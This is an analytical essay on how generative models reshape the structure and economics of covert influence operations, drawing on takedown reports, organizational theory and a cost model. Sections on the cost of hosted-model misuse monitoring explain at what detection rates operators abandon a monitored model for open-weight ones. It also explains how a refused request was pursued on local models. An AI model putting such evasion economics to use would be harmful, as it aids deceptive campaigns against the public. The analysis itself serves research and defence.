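# How cheap generative models change the organization and scale of influence operations

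## How an influence operation works and what a change of structure would mean

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding or faking who is behind it. Governments, political parties, companies and individuals all run them. Social media gave them a cheap way to reach strangers in other countries, but people still had to write the posts, and the best-known operations of the 2010s ran troll farms, offices of paid staff who posted under false names. Generative models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce text, images and video at very little cost, so software can do much of what troll farms paid people to do. It is unclear how influence operations will reorganize as a result. A few large producers could end up with most of the work, or it could be spread among many small ones.

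*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive attempt to shape what a chosen audience thinks. The message can be true, so an accurate article counts if the journalist who signs it does not exist. The audience can be foreign or domestic. The paper's examples include the Soviet Union's campaign in the 1980s to convince people that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a network in Tanzania that backed its own government and filed false copyright complaints against activists until Twitter removed it in 2021. Some operations try to stir up people who already agree rather than persuade anyone, and others fill a conversation with noise so that an awkward story gets less attention. Propaganda under a government's own name falls outside the definition, but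 many real cases mix open and hidden work, and the definition in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* covers any effort that relies on covert activity "in part or in whole".

### From the order to the report

Suppose a ministry wants to turn people in a neighboring country against a plan to lease a port to a foreign company. The steps it would go through are familiar. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into a chain of ten links, starting with acquiring assets such as email addresses, social media accounts, SIM cards and office buildings. Nimmo and Hutchins wrote for investigators who want to know where to break the chain, and they stress that many operations skip some links. It is easier to count labor by following the job as the people doing it would: tasking, audience research, writing,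 translation, accounts, distribution, and a report back to whoever pays.

Tasking means assigning the work. The ministry may use its own unit or hire a firm. Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard found both arrangements, as well as volunteers, in an inventory of 28 countries, and saw the work shift over time from military units toward private communications firms, according to Than (2020), in *Research summary*. The orders can be simple. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found one set when it banned accounts that defended the Russian leader of an alleged cult in a court case in Argentina. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes instructions for an operator in Pakistan to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily updates.

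Whoever takes the job then needs to know what local people already worry about, which local groups matter, and how people there talk. Operators who don't know these things give themselves away. Goldstein and colleagues mention misused idioms, repeated grammatical errors, and even a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. Models help with part of this. One ChatGPT user with ties to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked about electoral procedure in Burundi and Cameroon and sketched campaign options for Madagascar. Other operators still pay local people. A Russian operation in Latin America recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

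Writing used to be the bottleneck in influence operations. To look like a crowd, an operation needed a different voice for each account, and inventing them took so much work that automated networks often posted identical text, which made them easy to find. Long articles were even harder. At Inside Syria Media Center, a website that Russian military intelligence ran as a front, the operators began copying text between articles by different invented journalists, until an editor elsewhere noticed. Another Russian group then hired real freelancers, who looked into their employer and exposed it. A generative model removes most of this labor. For example, a single prompt from the Rybar-linked user produced seven different tweets.

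Influence operations also use generative models for translation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators of "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, gave ChatGPT long Russian texts, asked for a video script, and then asked for the script in French. Nobody with good French seems to have checked the finished videos. A caption in one of them has "ces" where "ses" belongs, a mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation.

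Every post also needs an account. A new account needs an email address or a phone number, and a persona (an invented identity) that someone has to keep in character. Producers can also buy existing accounts. A Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" had started out as "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operation got it from an unrelated supplier. Models help a little with accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

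Distribution is everything that puts content before an audience, including accounts and their followers, advertisements, websites and influencers. The seven tweets from that one prompt suggest how much it matters. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, drew more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, drew 57. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and the accounts surely differ in more than size, but the same model wrote all of them in one go, so the writing can hardly explain the gap.

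The last step is reporting to the sponsor, who often cannot see whether anyone did the work or whether it had any effect. Operators often use AI for this step. The Russians behind the Latin American operation used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Judging from how operators behaved, most of the labor before 2022 probably went into writing, translating and playing the personas. When Twitter gave automated accounts less weight in its trending lists, some well-funded state operators moved to more developed personas run by people, which must have increased the labor each account required. A model can now do nearly all of the writing, translating and report-drafting, and some of the research. It cannot give an account a history or a following, and somebody still has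 to choose the target and pay for the operation.

### How investigators describe a case

Most published cases follow the ABC scheme from François (2019), *Actors, Behaviors, Content*. Actors are the people behind a campaign, who hide their identity and intent. Behavior is the set of techniques that let a few people look like many, such as bot networks or paid engagement. Content is the material itself. A hoax from September 11, 2014 shows why it helps to consider the three separately. Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical plant in Louisiana, complete with fake videos. Officials soon recognized the content as false. It became clear later that the accounts were coordinating to imitate a local panic, and the platforms and the US government took some years more to confirm the actor, the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg. Alexandre Alaphilippe has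 since argued for adding distribution to the scheme, in Brookings' *Adding a “D” to the ABC disinformation framework*.

Platforms mostly act on behavior. Facebook's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in force since 2018, prohibits groups from working together through fake accounts to mislead others about who they are. When the company removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted on the operators' behavior, regardless of what they posted. The rule therefore applies equally to an office of eighty people and to two people with a chatbot. Because the rule targets behavior, a removal notice can list the accounts without revealing how many people ran them, which is the number that matters most here.

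How far an operation traveled is a separate matter, and for that investigators use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through Brookings in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays inside one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform, but does not break out further.
3. It reaches several real communities on several platforms.
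4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

None of five operations that OpenAI had disrupted by May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI first gave the Stop News operation a 3 because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. Researchers, including VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had used technical flaws to add content to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the score to 2. The operation's main X account had 172 followers. The Latin American operation, by contrast, was the first disrupted operation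 that OpenAI rated a 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

A high score does not prove that anyone changed their mind. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study that found no substantial effect on the political attitudes of Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017. The scale is also less suited to operations that don't seek a large audience. For example, some operators with links to Chinese law enforcement impersonated US officials to intimidate critics, which only requires reaching the person being intimidated.

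### Four levels at which the work can gather or scatter

Whether influence work is becoming more concentrated depends on whether one looks at sponsors, producers, tool suppliers or distribution. A sponsor is the government, party, company or person that wants the operation and usually pays for it. A producer is the organization or person that makes the content and runs the work from day to day. It may be part of the sponsor or a contractor, a private firm that does this for clients. A tool supplier provides the model, the software or the fake accounts. Distribution is a separate level because a producer may rely on someone else's audience, for example by paying an influencer. At each level, concentration is the share of all output that comes from the few largest participants.

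A hosted model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can monitor its users and ban them. OpenAI learned of the cases above through such monitoring. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it out of its maker's sight. Goldstein and colleagues noted that in September 2022 the largest fully public model was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones. By early 2026, OpenAI was describing a Chinese effort with hundreds of staff that ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. When ChatGPT refused to help a member of that effort plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign appears to have gone ahead anyway. So even if most operators use one company's hosted model, that company may have little power to stop them.

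Suppose the ministry in the port example hires ten small contractors, and each writes 1,000 posts a month. Eight use the same hosted model, and the other two each run a different open-weight model. Together they publish the 10,000 posts through 500 accounts, 20 per account.

| Level | Who is there | Largest one's share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One ministry | 100% |
| Producers | Ten contractors | 10% |
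| Tool suppliers | One hosted model, two open-weight models | 80% |
| Distribution | 500 accounts | 0.2% |

This operation is fully concentrated by sponsor, since it has only one, but its posts are spread evenly across 500 accounts. If the ministry dismissed nine of the contractors and gave all the work to one that uses the hosted model, the largest producer's share would jump from 10 to 100 percent. Someone watching the accounts would notice nothing, because the same 500 accounts would still post 20 times each. The concentration of distribution also depends on whether it is measured by views or by posts. If one account belongs to an influencer who brings in 600,000 of the month's million views, that account has 60 percent of the views but still only 0.2 percent of the posts.

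Rybar is a real case that partly fits this structure. One ChatGPT user wrote comments that then appeared on various X and Telegram accounts with no declared tie to the network. The same user drafted a list of services for unnamed clients, and the user's most ambitious plan for Africa had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the sales pitches, so the clients may never have existed.

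### Two expectations, and what could settle them

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper propaganda to attract more propagandists, and more varied ones. They also expected outsourced firms to become more important, since a propagandist for hire who automates the writing gains an edge over competitors. Taken further, these expectations lead to conflicting forecasts about who will produce propaganda. Many small producers could flourish, because one person with a chatbot can now write as much as an office once did. Or a few large firms could take most of the work, because they already have clients, established accounts and ready audiences, all of which remain scarce. The forecasts conflict only about producers, since the number of sponsors could easily grow while all of them buy from the same few contractors.

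There are three kinds of evidence. Cost models compare the cost of a campaign with and without generative models, and so suggest what size of producer has the cost advantage, though the results depend on assumed wages and output. Leaked internal records give staff numbers, budgets and quotas, but only for a few organizations. Takedown data, the public record of networks that platforms and AI companies have removed, cover far more operations, but only those that were detected.

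## What organizational theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have long studied why large organizations do some kinds of work and small ones do others. Their theories can be tested against the cost models, leaked records and takedown data. Most were developed for ordinary companies, so they need adjusting for work that has to stay hidden, and some of them conflict.

### Fixed costs and rented tools

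Large producers have an advantage when much of the cost is fixed, meaning that it stays the same however much they publish. Suppose a producer spends $1 million building its own language model, and running the model then costs one cent a post. At 100,000 posts, each post costs about $10. At 100 million, each costs two cents. Goldstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a producer that trains a large model from scratch for one short campaign may pay a lot per post, but that with a public model, or one that serves enough campaigns, the cost per post falls toward the price of electricity.

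Renting a tool removes the fixed cost of buying it. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, mentions that a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and a workroom and get looms and yarn on credit. A hosted model offers a propagandist much the same arrangement. Small open-weight models lower the barrier further because they run on ordinary computers, and *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that strong propaganda capabilities are now within reach of small organizations and even individuals.

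Cheap writing favors small producers, but distribution still has high fixed costs, which favor large ones. An account with 600,000 followers takes time or money to acquire, but each additional post is free. A producer that runs twenty campaigns through the account spreads the expense across all of them, while a newcomer with one campaign bears it all. Cheap writing may even make this advantage matter more, because good text no longer sets anyone apart.

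Large producers may also learn faster. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI agents generate data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the company copies the improvement to all of them. Costs then keep falling as output grows, which favors concentration. Goldstein and colleagues thought propagandists might do something similar by adjusting a model using records of how users responded to earlier posts. It is unclear how much they would gain, because likes and views don't reliably show whether anyone changed their mind.

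### Hiring a contractor or doing the work in-house

Coase's main question was why companies exist when people could buy each task from one another. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. A company grows until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task outside. Coase expected companies to form where the buyer can't settle the details of the work until later. This is often true of influence work, since a sponsor cannot know in January which news story it will want to exploit in June.

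Oliver Williamson developed a testable theory of when a buyer should use the market and when it should own its supplier. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argues that the market serves buyers well when the work is generic. When a supplier has to make investments that lose value in any other use, buyer and supplier come to depend on each other, and the buyer is often better off owning the supplier. A post praising a government is generic, but a persona with a three-year history of complaints about one port has little value to any other client. The theory therefore suggests that sponsors will buy posts and keep their most specialized personas and local knowledge in-house.

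Researchers had published more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006, and the results broadly supported it. But unlike an ordinary buyer, a ministry that has bought fake accounts cannot sue its contractor over a failed deal without admitting what it bought. Covert sponsors are therefore probably more likely than a company buying software to do the work in-house or use contractors they already know.

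Generative models change the cost of both options. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services, gives a formula for the choice. A client should do a category of work itself once it needs at least q units a year, where

q = F / (p − c)

Here F is the yearly fixed cost of keeping an in-house team, p is the contractor's price per unit, and c is the client's own cost per unit. The formula applies only when p is larger than c. If p is smaller, the client should always hire the contractor.

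Take the ministry that wants to stop a port lease and needs 10,000 posts a month, or 120,000 a year. With invented prices, the choice looks like this:

| Situation | F | c | p | Break-even posts a year | Yearly cost in-house | Yearly cost of contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a model | $600,000 | $3 | $6 | 200,000 | $960,000 | $720,000 |
| Only the ministry uses one | $200,000 | $1 | $6 | 40,000 | $320,000 | $720,000 |
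| Contractors use one too, and cut prices | $200,000 | $1 | $2 | 200,000 | $320,000 | $240,000 |

The ministry starts by hiring contractors, brings the work in-house when it gets a model, and returns to contractors once they pass on their own savings. It ends up with the same arrangement as before at a third of the price. The legal study concludes more generally that AI's net effect on the choice between contractors and in-house work is ambiguous. Coase made a similar point in a footnote about the telephone, which could make companies larger or smaller depending on whether it did more to lower the cost of organizing work inside a company or of buying it on the market.

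Whether sponsors keep hiring contractors depends a lot on how fast contractors' prices fall. If dozens of contractors rent the same models and compete openly, prices should drop and sponsors should keep hiring. But a covert sponsor may find it hard to shop around, and a contractor whose client can't easily switch has little reason to cut its price.

The formula also applies to one category of work at a time, so the ministry could write its own posts and still buy the accounts that publish them. *Going Headless?* (2026) gives a general reason for such splits. Customers used to buy a finished bundle because assembling the parts themselves was too much trouble. AI agents reduce that trouble, so customers will pay only for the parts that remain hard to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) likewise predicts that companies will shrink as agents make markets cheaper to use, except where the work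 depends on records and systems that are costly to move. Text is the easy part of an influence contractor's work, so a contractor with no accounts or audience of its own may have little left to sell.

Contractors do have one advantage, which is easier access to models. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that many propaganda firms also work as marketing or public relations agencies, which have legitimate uses for a hosted model and will probably get access to one. Model providers can more easily refuse a government propaganda office.

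### Quotas, shirking and false reports

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) notes that Williamson's predictions about software purchases hold up less neatly when the buyer has trouble measuring what it gets. Influence work is an extreme case. It suffers from a principal-agent problem, in which the payer (the principal) struggles to get hired people (the agents) to do what it wants because it cannot see their work.

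The best worked example comes from South Korea, where the National Intelligence Service secretly used Twitter to support Park Geun-hye in the 2012 presidential election. Court proceedings later revealed which accounts its officers had run, so Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, could study 1,008 accounts known to be fake. They argue that supervisors can easily count personas and posts but need time to judge whether they are original. Staff who work mainly for the pay will therefore produce just enough low-quality accounts and messages to meet the target. For instance, they post the same text from several accounts, whereas ordinary users almost never post identical text at the same moment.

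A principal can respond by putting everyone in one office, or by paying for hours instead of posts. This is expensive and leaves traces, since the accounts tend to stop posting when the staff go home. Keller and colleagues used such patterns to find another 921 suspect accounts. In a follow-up, Keller, Schoch and colleagues found significantly more of these coordination patterns in ten hidden campaigns than among regular users.

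Replacing operators with software would avoid their salaries and their shirking, but in 2020 Keller and colleagues doubted that it would work. Russia and China still employed large numbers of people, which suggested to them that convincing automated accounts either did not exist or were hard to program. Generative models have removed much of that difficulty. An operator who wants to finish early can now ask for fifty different versions of a message, and these hide the campaign better than the messages diligent operators used to write themselves.

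Generative models do less for the sponsor, however, because they make it harder to judge a producer's work by counting posts. One operator in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. When people wrote every post, meeting that quota was at least evidence of a day's work. With a model it can take a few minutes, so the sponsor can't learn much from the quota. The sponsor has to look at something harder to count, such as how many real people saw the posts, and a producer can fake that too by buying engagement. Williamson's comparison of markets and companies implies that this problem is worse with contractors than with employees. Contractors keep what they earn, so they have stronger incentives than salaried staff, including an incentive to inflate whatever number the client pays for.

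Models also need supervision. Goldstein and colleagues expected unreliable models to increase demand for skilled operators to check their output, though they allowed that some nonsense is acceptable in a campaign meant only to confuse. Models have become far more reliable since then, so this matters less now.

Influence operations will probably have fewer managers supervising writers, but just as much trouble between sponsors and producers. Their staff need not shrink in proportion. The study of legal services notes that in-house lawyers who save time with AI may take on more work, and the Chinese operation that OpenAI described in early 2026 had hundreds of staff even though it was already running its own models.

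### Control and secrecy

A company that distrusts its staff can ask for more reports, but in a covert organization, an enemy might find each report. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro studies this conflict between control and secrecy in terrorist groups. He asks whether the tools these groups use to control their members also create weaknesses that governments can exploit.

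Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, models the conflict with two people, a leader who knows which target would best serve the cause and an operative who does not. The leader can tell the operative about the target, but each message raises the risk that the government identifies them, which makes the attack more likely to fail. The operative's goals may also differ slightly from the leader's. The leader must therefore either say little and get the wrong attack or say more and risk exposure.

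Real groups keep more written records than one would expect. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group, required members to report their travel expenses, and al-Qaida units in Africa filed detailed expense reports in the early 1990s. Shapiro thinks such paperwork persists partly because it also shows subordinates what their leaders care about. Troll farms presumably keep spreadsheets for similar reasons, and outsiders can use leaked spreadsheets to count the staff.

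Generative models ease the conflict in one respect, because an operation that needs fewer people is less likely to leak. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 55 percent with 80 people and about 2 percent with two. Using a model instead of freelancers also removes people who might become curious about who hired them, as did the freelance journalists who exposed a Russian operation.

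On the other hand, a small team has to tell the model what it wants. The prompt does the job of the leader's message in Shapiro's model, and the maker of a hosted model has a record of it, while a staff meeting might leave none. The team can avoid that record by running an open-weight model itself, though the output is somewhat worse and someone has to be able to run the machines. OpenAI, which took part in the 2023 forecast, expected propagandists to move toward open-weight models if the best models stayed under their makers' control. An open-weight model also doesn't remove every trace. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* reports that AI personas keep a remarkably stable style, which helps sustain an operation but may also help investigators spot it.

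How much this matters depends on the consequences of exposure. In Shapiro's cases, an operation failed if the government discovered it. An influence operation approved by its own government usually loses some accounts when exposed and opens new ones, so its producer can be large and keep extensive records. The pressure to stay small should fall mostly on producers whose own authorities might prosecute them and on companies with a reputation to protect.

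### Who directs and who carries out

*Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (Thiele, Milzner et al., 2025) also treats the consequences of exposure as central to working out who is behind a campaign. It separates the principal who commissions a campaign from the agents who carry it out and the audience they want to reach. Investigators normally see only the posts and accounts because principals usually outsource the work, as Thiele explains in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026).

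Thiele and colleagues drew on 62 empirical studies to choose three features of a campaign that an outsider can observe. These are scale (the number of accounts, posts and platforms, and how long the campaign lasts), elaborateness (the care put into the content) and disguise (the effort put into hiding). Rating each feature high or low gives eight types of campaign. Russian operations that impersonated Black Lives Matter activists rate high on all three, a type the researchers call high-stakes mass persuasion. During the Syrian civil war, networks of accounts repeatedly posted identical messages and barely tried to hide, which makes them low-stakes flooding. Accounts linked to the Chinese embassy in London promoted the ambassador with repetitive text but put a good deal of effort into disguise, posing as British users. Every type has recognizable real examples except low-stakes targeting,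 which may be rare or may just escape detection.

The researchers treat an operation's scale and elaborateness as signs of the principal's resources and strategy, and disguise as a sign of what the principal stands to lose. Cheap models weaken the inference about resources. Carefully written content used to suggest a sponsor with money, but co-author Annett Heft says language models could make it much easier and cheaper to produce. An investigator who sees a hundred polished articles can therefore conclude much less about the size of the organization behind them.

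The decision to commission a campaign has a formula too. In simplified letters, the version in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* is

value = W × U − (1 − W) × L − D × P × S − C

Whether a campaign is worth running depends on its cost, the chance and value of success, the loss from failing, the chances of detection and of punishment once detected, and the cost of that punishment. Suppose a small party sees a 5 percent chance of gaining $1 million and loses nothing if it fails. It also faces a 20 percent chance of detection and, if detected, a 50 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty. The expected gain is $50,000 and the expected penalty is $10,000, so the campaign pays only if it costs less than $40,000. If a generative model cuts the cost from $100,000 to $20,000, the campaign falls below that threshold and the party goes ahead.

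With a penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $100,000, and the party should stay out even if the campaign were free. So cheaper content should mainly draw in sponsors who have little to lose or don't expect to be caught. If that is right, many of the newcomers will publish polished text but take little care to hide their involvement, a combination that was unusual when good text was expensive.

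### What forecasters expected in January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues based their forecast partly on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Among actors, they expected more propagandists and stronger contractors. In behavior, they expected larger campaigns and new tactics, above all chatbots that argue with people one at a time. They also expected expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others, to become cheaper. In content, they expected messages to become more persuasive, because a model can make up for a writer's poor knowledge of the target's language and culture. They expected propaganda to become harder to find as well, since investigators had often caught campaigns by their copied text.

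The evidence was strongest for content. In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators in the United States. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. Another experiment found that articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda.

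The evidence that generative models would bring in new propagandists was anecdotal. One researcher adapted a public model and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts on the message board 4chan. A medical student submitted machine-written comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid program, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. These cases show that one person can publish convincing text in bulk. They don't show that many people want to do this or that strangers would pay attention, and a forecast of more propagandists needs evidence of both.

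The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. It gives no dates or quantities, and Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident only that language models would be useful to propagandists, without knowing exactly how. Takedown reports now allow a partial check, but a shortage of detected cases could mean either that the expected propagandists never appeared or that they became harder to find, which was also part of the forecast.

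### Predictions to check against the cases

The table turns each argument into something that staff lists, contracts or takedown reports could show.

| Argument | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented tools remove fixed costs | Very small producers match the output of former offices | Teams of a few people publish thousands of items a month | High output still comes only from offices with dozens of writers |
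| Audiences have high fixed costs | Views stay concentrated even as producers multiply | Small producers publish a lot and reach few people unless they pay for someone else's audience | Newcomers regularly reach real communities with their own new accounts |
| Make or buy | Sponsors stop paying for text and keep paying for distribution | Budgets move toward accounts, influencers and local staff | Contractors still earn most of their money from writing |
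| Principal-agent problem | Supervision of writers declines, but producers still mislead sponsors | Post quotas lose importance, and reports to sponsors exaggerate reach | Offices keep as many supervisors per writer as before, or sponsors get accurate reports |
| Control against secrecy | Producers shrink where exposure is costly and stay large where a state protects them | Large staffs survive mainly under friendly governments, and banned users switch to open-weight models | Protected producers shrink just as fast, or banned users give up |
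| Stakes of the sponsor | New sponsors have little to lose | Polished content appears with careless disguise | Newcomers hide as carefully as governments do |
| The January 2023 forecast | More kinds of sponsors appear, and contractors gain ground | The list of sponsors grows, and more of them use firms | The same few governments keep running most operations themselves |

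## A cost model of human and machine-written propaganda

In the early 2020s, some researchers doubted that language models would save propagandists money, because paid writers were already cheap and someone would still have to check the models' output. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) expresses the question in a few algebraic formulas. Its prices are out of date, but the formulas still work with new ones.

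### The price of one post

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts in that time, each post costs w/L dollars. Musser took his ranges for w and L from Russian job advertisements and press reports about troll farms, and they imply a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 per post. He drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges (Monte Carlo sampling), and the average cost was $0.44 per post.

With a model, the staff review posts instead of writing them, and the cost of each usable post becomes

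(w/(αL) + IC) / p

The letters are Musser's own, and p and L have different meanings here than in the earlier formulas.

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt for and review a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Inference cost, the price of running the model once | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
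| p | Share of outputs good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit | Left open, from 0 to 1 |

The cost per output is divided by p, the share of outputs that are usable, because the operator also pays for the rejected ones. If three in four are usable, each usable post costs as much as one and a third outputs.

Suppose a human-written post costs $0.44, a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, the model costs $0.01 per output, and the share of usable outputs, p, is 0.75. Reviewing one output costs $0.44/5, or $0.088. Adding the model's cost gives $0.098 per output, and dividing by 0.75 gives about $0.13 per usable post. The operator saves about $0.31 per post, or 70 percent. Review accounts for about nine tenths of the $0.13.

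A language model can save money even if most of its outputs are unusable. If its running cost is negligible, it saves money whenever α, the speed of reviewing outputs relative to writing by hand, is greater than 1/p, where p is the share of outputs that are usable. A reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer can therefore discard nearly four in five outputs and still save money. Musser found that, on average, human writing and machine writing with human review cost the same when 25 percent of outputs are usable, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 51 percent.

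Most of that uncertainty comes from α, which is also the input with the weakest evidence. Musser had no measurements of propagandists at work, so he based the range on studies of programmers using code-completion tools. The evidence on p was more direct, though thin. Researchers had GPT-3, already an old model in 2023, write 18 articles making the same claims as known propaganda, and 16 of them (89 percent) made the intended point.

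Over 10 million posts, a model whose output is usable 75 percent of the time would save about $3 million on average, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some campaigns have been this large. Musser estimated from files Twitter had released that accounts tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by December 2021, and accounts tied to Turkey about 15 million. But simple software had produced some of these tweets, including many Quran verses, and a language model would save little on posts that nobody was paid to write.

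### Adding distribution and fixed costs

The 70 percent saving applies only to writing. Suppose that distributing a post, including the accounts needed, costs another $0.44. A human-written post would then cost $0.88 in total and a machine-written one $0.57, a saving of 35 percent. The $0.44 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If distribution cost $3.96 a post, nine times the cost of human writing, the operator would save only 7 percent. Musser noted that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than producing the content, so 35 percent may well be too high.

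A fixed cost favors large operations because they recover it sooner. If a producer spends $100,000 on software and training before it can use a model, and then saves $0.31 a post, it breaks even after about 323,000 posts. One person writing 15 posts an hour for 160 hours a month produces 2,400 posts. If staff keep posting at that rate after adopting the model, an office of eighty would break even in less than two months, while a team of two would need more than five years.

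Setting up a model cost far less than that, so large producers had less of an advantage than the higher figure would imply. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting a public model to perform about as well as GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. A propagandist who spent $600 would recover it after about 1,900 posts, fewer than one writer produces in a month. Renting a hosted model costs almost nothing up front.

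Musser also considered a state that trains a new model from scratch. The analysis supposed that the state would spend $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, and get outputs that were always usable. Compared with spending $600 to adapt an existing model whose outputs are usable 85 percent of the time, this would save money only after about 410 million posts (the interval is 82 million to 1.1 billion). One well-known estimate is that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and no single office would recover the cost of training. The investment would also depend on nobody releasing a better free model in the meantime, which would have been a bad assumption in 2023.

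### What monitoring costs the operator

Musser uses two more symbols for the monitoring of a hosted model. The chance that the maker detects misuse is λ for each output, and P is what the operator loses each time, mainly the labor of opening a new account. He set P at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's wages, or $6.84 on average. The cost per usable post becomes

(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

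In the worked example, a 1 percent chance of detection raises the cost of a machine-written post from $0.13 to $0.22, still half the price of a human-written one. At 4 percent, the cost reaches about $0.50, and hiring writers would be cheaper. Musser also estimates that propagandists would stop using the model at an average detection rate of 4 percent, with an interval of 0.9 to 12 percent. At 4 percent, the model's maker would ban an account after about 25 outputs. In his summary of the paper for CSET, the Georgetown research center where he worked, Musser wrote that a 10 percent detection rate, which could eliminate the entire saving, would be extremely hard to achieve.

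All this assumes that the only alternative is to pay people. If the operator can download an open-weight model instead, it will leave the hosted one as soon as

Pλ > (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

where p₁ is the usable share for the hosted model and p₂ the share for the open-weight one. The right-hand side is the extra reviewing that the weaker model requires. With p₁ at 0.75 and p₂ at 0.70, it comes to $0.007, so the operator switches once the maker catches it more than about once in 1,000 outputs. Better monitoring beyond that point costs the operator nothing, because it has already left.

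Monitoring can therefore cost an operator at most the difference in cost between using the two models. Musser calculated that this maximum is under $250,000 over 10 million posts if the open-weight model is 90 percent as good as the hosted one and both produce usable text more than half the time. He also gives a figure of $740,000 for an open-weight model that is 70 percent reliable, apparently against a hosted one at 75 percent. The formula gives only about $93,000 for that case with the inputs above, so $740,000 is probably a mistake.

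Fixed costs keep some small operators on hosted models. Musser found that if a hosted model's maker detects misuse once in 1,000 outputs, adapting an equally good open-weight model for $600 becomes cheaper after about 130,000 posts. Below that volume, it makes sense to accept an occasional ban. AI companies therefore probably catch a disproportionate number of small operators, which matters when their takedown reports are used as evidence of the size of influence operations.

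### The same sums with 2026 prices

In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output from GPT-4, its best model. A token is a short piece of text, and a typical post has about 40 of them. By July 2026, cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on American companies to justify their prices, and OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model, Luna, by about 80 percent (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The version that followed in September costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026), so its output price is 1/120 of GPT-4's.

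The prices of the best models have fallen much more slowly. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's top model at $8 and $40. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, falls in between, at $2 and $10 when hosted by its Chinese maker, Moonshot (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Musser counted only the 40 tokens of the post itself. Models now usually read a long prompt and reason before they answer, and the operator pays for those tokens too. If each post takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, Luna costs $0.00035 a post, Kimi $0.007, and Astra $0.028, slightly above the top of Musser's range. An operator who can wait for results may pay less, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50 percent discount for work submitted in batches.

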